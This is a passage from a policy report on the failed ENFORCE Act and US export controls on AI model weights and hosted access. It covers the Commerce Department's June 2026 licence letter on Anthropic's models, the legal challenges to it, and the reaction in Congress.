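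SIIA also argued that licensing does not suit AI because the systems are "constantly learning and adapting". This is mostly wrong for deployed language models, whose weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. But developers change them often, and SIIA was right that these adjustments could leave a licence out of date. It noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, had recommended controls on chips and not on models, partly for this reason. SIIA had a stronger objection that nobody had agreed on how to measure the relevant risks, even though the bill would have made legal duties depend on them.

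SIIA wanted Congress to wait instead. Biden's executive order already required developers to report on powerful models, and the new US AI Safety Institute could assess them if Congress gave it enough money. Lawmakers could then decide whether to go further. This was sensible advice while the order lasted, but an executive order was a fragile substitute for a statute because the next president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

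Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, doubted that controls on closed models would give the United States the advantage over China that the White House wanted. He told Axios that it would be too difficult to track where the software went. He also expected the controls to hurt companies like OpenAI and help open-source companies like Meta.

His second point exposes a tension in the supporters' position. McCaul's promise to leave open models alone made the bill easier to defend on free-speech grounds, but foreign customers could still have downloaded an open model instead of applying for a closed one. The control would have mattered only to the extent that closed models were better than open ones. Covering open models would have removed that alternative but revived the objections about publication.

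Tracking is also a real problem, though it differs by type of transfer. BIS can check a buyer before a company sells a copy of its weights, but it cannot easily tell whether the buyer has copied them again. With hosted access, the weights are not transferred, but it is hard to know who is using them. When Commerce required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both for everyone.

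### Controls after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. A licence requirement for the weights themselves has to apply before publication. After that, the government would have to control things that people cannot copy for free, such as the chips needed to run a large model or the services of the engineers who adapt it. The ENFORCE Act's powers over supporting activities could have covered those engineers, at least the American ones.

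American controls on weights cannot reach a model that a Chinese company trained and released itself. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that the United States is wrong to think it can stay ahead by keeping its best models to itself. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users in other countries towards Chinese models.

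By the summer of 2026, some Trump administration officials were also suggesting a different kind of restriction, on Chinese open models, in retaliation for what they said was the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Later signatories, including OpenAI and Google, brought the total to 77, but Anthropic and Amazon did not sign, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. By September, Lawfare counted more than 230 supporters besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

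The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer cannot control them after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models.

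The argument about defenders is only partly convincing. Open release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders, whereas Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave selected defenders a head start. But a company that chooses which defenders get access will leave most of them out, and small organisations without access to a closed model may have no substitute for an open one.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts the signatories' case against a ban but argues that it does not justify exempting open models from safety requirements. In its view, developers of open models, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This duty would apply before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it. It would also cover misuse inside the United States,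 a danger that export controls do little to address, according to another article in Just Security.

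## What became of the bill, and what has the government done without it?

The ENFORCE Act had wide support in committee but never got a vote on the House floor. McCaul gathered eleven cosponsors, seven Republicans and four Democrats, including Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. On 22 May 2024 the committee voted 43 to 3 to send an amended version to the full House. LegiScan doesn't name the three who voted no, so it is unclear whether they shared the critics' objections. The site lists no later action on the bill.

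### The defence bill and the September appeal

In June McCaul tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. Congress passes one every year, so members use it to carry measures that might never get floor time of their own. The House Rules Committee chooses which amendments the House may debate, and its *House Report 118-551* (2024) lists the 350 it allowed. McCaul's AI proposal is not among them, and the only amendment under his name was for a study of how military hospitals sterilise medical instruments.

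The committee did not explain in its report why it excluded the amendment. The exclusion is weak evidence of hostility to the proposal, because the amendments are numbered past 1,000 and most of them were also excluded. The committee held ten votes on reviving excluded amendments, on subjects from the Iraq war to fertility treatment for federal employees, but none concerned export controls.

By September the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in what its supporters called "China Week". The Foundation for American Innovation and its co-signatories asked House leaders to pass the ENFORCE Act next, and the Senate to follow. They mentioned no Senate version of the bill, and there does not appear to have been one. That autumn SIIA again urged Congress not to pass the ENFORCE Act, and to prioritise legislation on AI safety research and standards instead. The bill expired with the 118th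 Congress on 3 January 2025.

There is no direct evidence that critics stopped the ENFORCE Act. Industry opposition may have mattered, or House leaders may have had other priorities. Most bills never get a floor vote, including many that nobody strongly opposes.

McCaul does not appear to have reintroduced the bill in 2025 or 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 22 measures considered in one markup in April 2026. Most of them concern export controls, but the ENFORCE Act is not among them. Some of the bill's old supporters had also turned to other measures. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who signed the 2024 appeal, also signed FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter asking Congress to put five measures into the next defence bill. Four of them concern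 chips or the equipment for making them. The fifth would punish "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. None would give BIS a general power to license exports of models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The sponsors had argued that BIS lacked clear authority over AI models, but Fenwick's *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024), a law firm's note on the bill, pointed out that BIS could already identify and regulate emerging technologies under ECRA. BIS evidently thought its authority was sufficient, since it published the AI Diffusion Rule without new legislation on 15 January 2025, twelve days after the bill expired.

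The rule mainly limited exports of advanced chips worldwide, but it also required a licence to export the weights of some AI models. This requirement covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order on AI. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The second exemption partly answered the complaint that foreign customers would download an open model instead of applying for a closed one.

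No company ever had to comply with the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally do so until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For those eighteen months, the regulations contained a control on model weights that the government had promised not to enforce.

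The rule is strong evidence against Krishnamoorthi's claim that the government had no authority to act. It is weaker evidence against McCaul's claim that the authority was unclear, because no judge decided whether ECRA covers weights. BIS never enforced the rule, so no developer had much reason to challenge it in court. The agency's position was at least reasonable. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, concludes that giving a foreign person access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model.

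### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce placed export controls on two AI models by sending the company that made them an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, naming particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often come before a broader public rule.

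On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to share advanced models with the government before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

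The most detailed legal account of the episode is the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, a user could have the models find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them. The ENFORCE Act had listed a very similar cyber capability in its definition of a covered system. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them. Many cybersecurity professionals also dismissed the government's concerns as ill-founded, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

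On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence. It did not ease restrictions for customers of Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). (S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal.)

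### Was access to the models an export?

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 1758(b) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)) lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

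The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the rule concerns particular countries, while the letter applied worldwide, to spies and civilians alike. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The Harvard essay adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

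Section 1758 has no such list of countries, so it is the better legal basis for a worldwide control. But it covers only technologies that the government has first identified through a formal process, and neither Mayer Brown nor the Harvard essay mentions such an identification for Anthropic's models. If there was none, a challenger could argue that Commerce had skipped this step.

Both provisions also require an item to control and someone exporting it. Mayer Brown considers the government's position new on both points. Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as the item to control, but the letter named the models themselves. To count as technology under ECRA, information must be necessary for some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before Fable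 5 existed.

Access is the harder problem, because customers of a hosted model receive answers but never the weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years.

The government could answer that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as a copy of it. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by sending them huge numbers of questions. The Harvard essay rejects this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, but the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreign person in the United States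 as an export. BIS has also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, although copying an AI model's abilities through distillation may well be more practical than reverse engineering most software.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who wrote about weights and free speech, has suggested a different theory, that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a weapon. This would avoid the access problem, because the developer plainly releases the answer to the user. But it would support controls only on particular answers, and the letter restricted both models entirely.

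The June letter therefore gives some support to the sponsors' original complaint. BIS could act without the ENFORCE Act, and Anthropic complied within hours, but the letter's legal basis was shaky. The bill would have made that basis much stronger, because it covered AI systems as such and plausibly covered hosted access too.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company was building Fable 5 into its products and employs developers who work from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Those developers would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had found a way to restore the model for Americans.

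Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

It also argues that Fable 5 is protected informational material. ECRA incorporates IEEPA's protection for such material, although the Harvard essay treats it as a limit that the EAR lack. Section 1758, on which Commerce relied, has its own version. The June 2024 text of the ENFORCE Act would have deleted the version in section 1758, so Legion would have had a weaker case if McCaul's amendment had become law.

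No court appears to have ruled on these issues. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for an injunction to stop. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they can let it continue if the government stopped the disputed conduct voluntarily and might resume it. Legion could point out that Commerce never conceded that the letter was unlawful. If the case ends without a decision, the government's theory of access will remain untested, and the government could use it again in another letter.

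### How Congress reacted

Members of Congress were wary from the start. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told CyberScoop that the order was "pretty extreme" and that he was sceptical because of the administration's known hostility to Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, criticised an "ad hoc approach" in which political appointees made the decisions and companies had to guess how to comply.

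Republicans were more cautious. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the same committee, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national-security issue, but he warned against cutting off allies and the people who defend American networks. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he would withhold judgment until he had been briefed.

In July Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global reported. Kessler said that is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the interagency process for licence applications. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement alone, even though it needs other departments' views before it grants a licence under that requirement.

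Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks itself. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

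Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order. The order describes its system as voluntary, but a developer who heard Kessler's answer might reasonably have doubted that it was.

Anthropic had said on the day of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Meeks complained at the hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, although the ENFORCE Act, which he had cosponsored, would have permitted such letters for AI systems.

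### McCaul's bill on private letters

McCaul had already turned against is-informed letters. His Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act (H.R. 8284) passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, seven weeks before the Anthropic letter. In *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026), he called the letters "shadow regulations". He said a company could receive one while its competitor carried on without knowing that the rules had changed. He also objected that Commerce was making national-security decisions without the Departments of War and State.

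Four days after the Anthropic letter, McCaul proposed adding the bill to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (McCaul, 2026) would require Commerce to handle licences arising from an is-informed letter through the same interagency process as other licences. Such a letter would lapse after 60 days unless Commerce published it or issued a regulation setting out its terms.

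This would have changed little in Anthropic's case. The letter lasted only 18 days, well short of the 60-day limit. The interagency requirement applies to the licences that follow a letter, and the text does not clearly require other departments to approve the letter itself. Read literally, the text also starts the 60 days only when Commerce issues a licence or other authorisation, so a letter might never lapse if Commerce approved nothing under it. McCaul presumably intended the 60 days to start with the letter, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

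Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in June (O'Kane, 2026, *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*). The House bill was still waiting for a floor vote at the time.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Senate did not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the 118th Congress ended, and supporters brought it back as H.R. 2683 in the House and S. 3519 in the Senate. The bill was still pending at the end of June 2026. FDD Action wanted it in the defence bill, and Mike Lawler of New York, another former cosponsor of the ENFORCE Act, proposed an amendment to put it there. It is unclear whether the House voted on his amendment or McCaul's.

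*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under American export jurisdiction. Its supporters mainly have rented chips in mind, but the definition is not limited to chips, and a model on a server in Virginia could well count as such an item. If so, the bill would give BIS the power over hosted models that the agency claimed in the Anthropic letter. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, though Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has.

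BIS has since dealt with part of the chip problem itself. The November 2026 rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies later. The rule applies only to exports or transfers of chips, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips already in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals.
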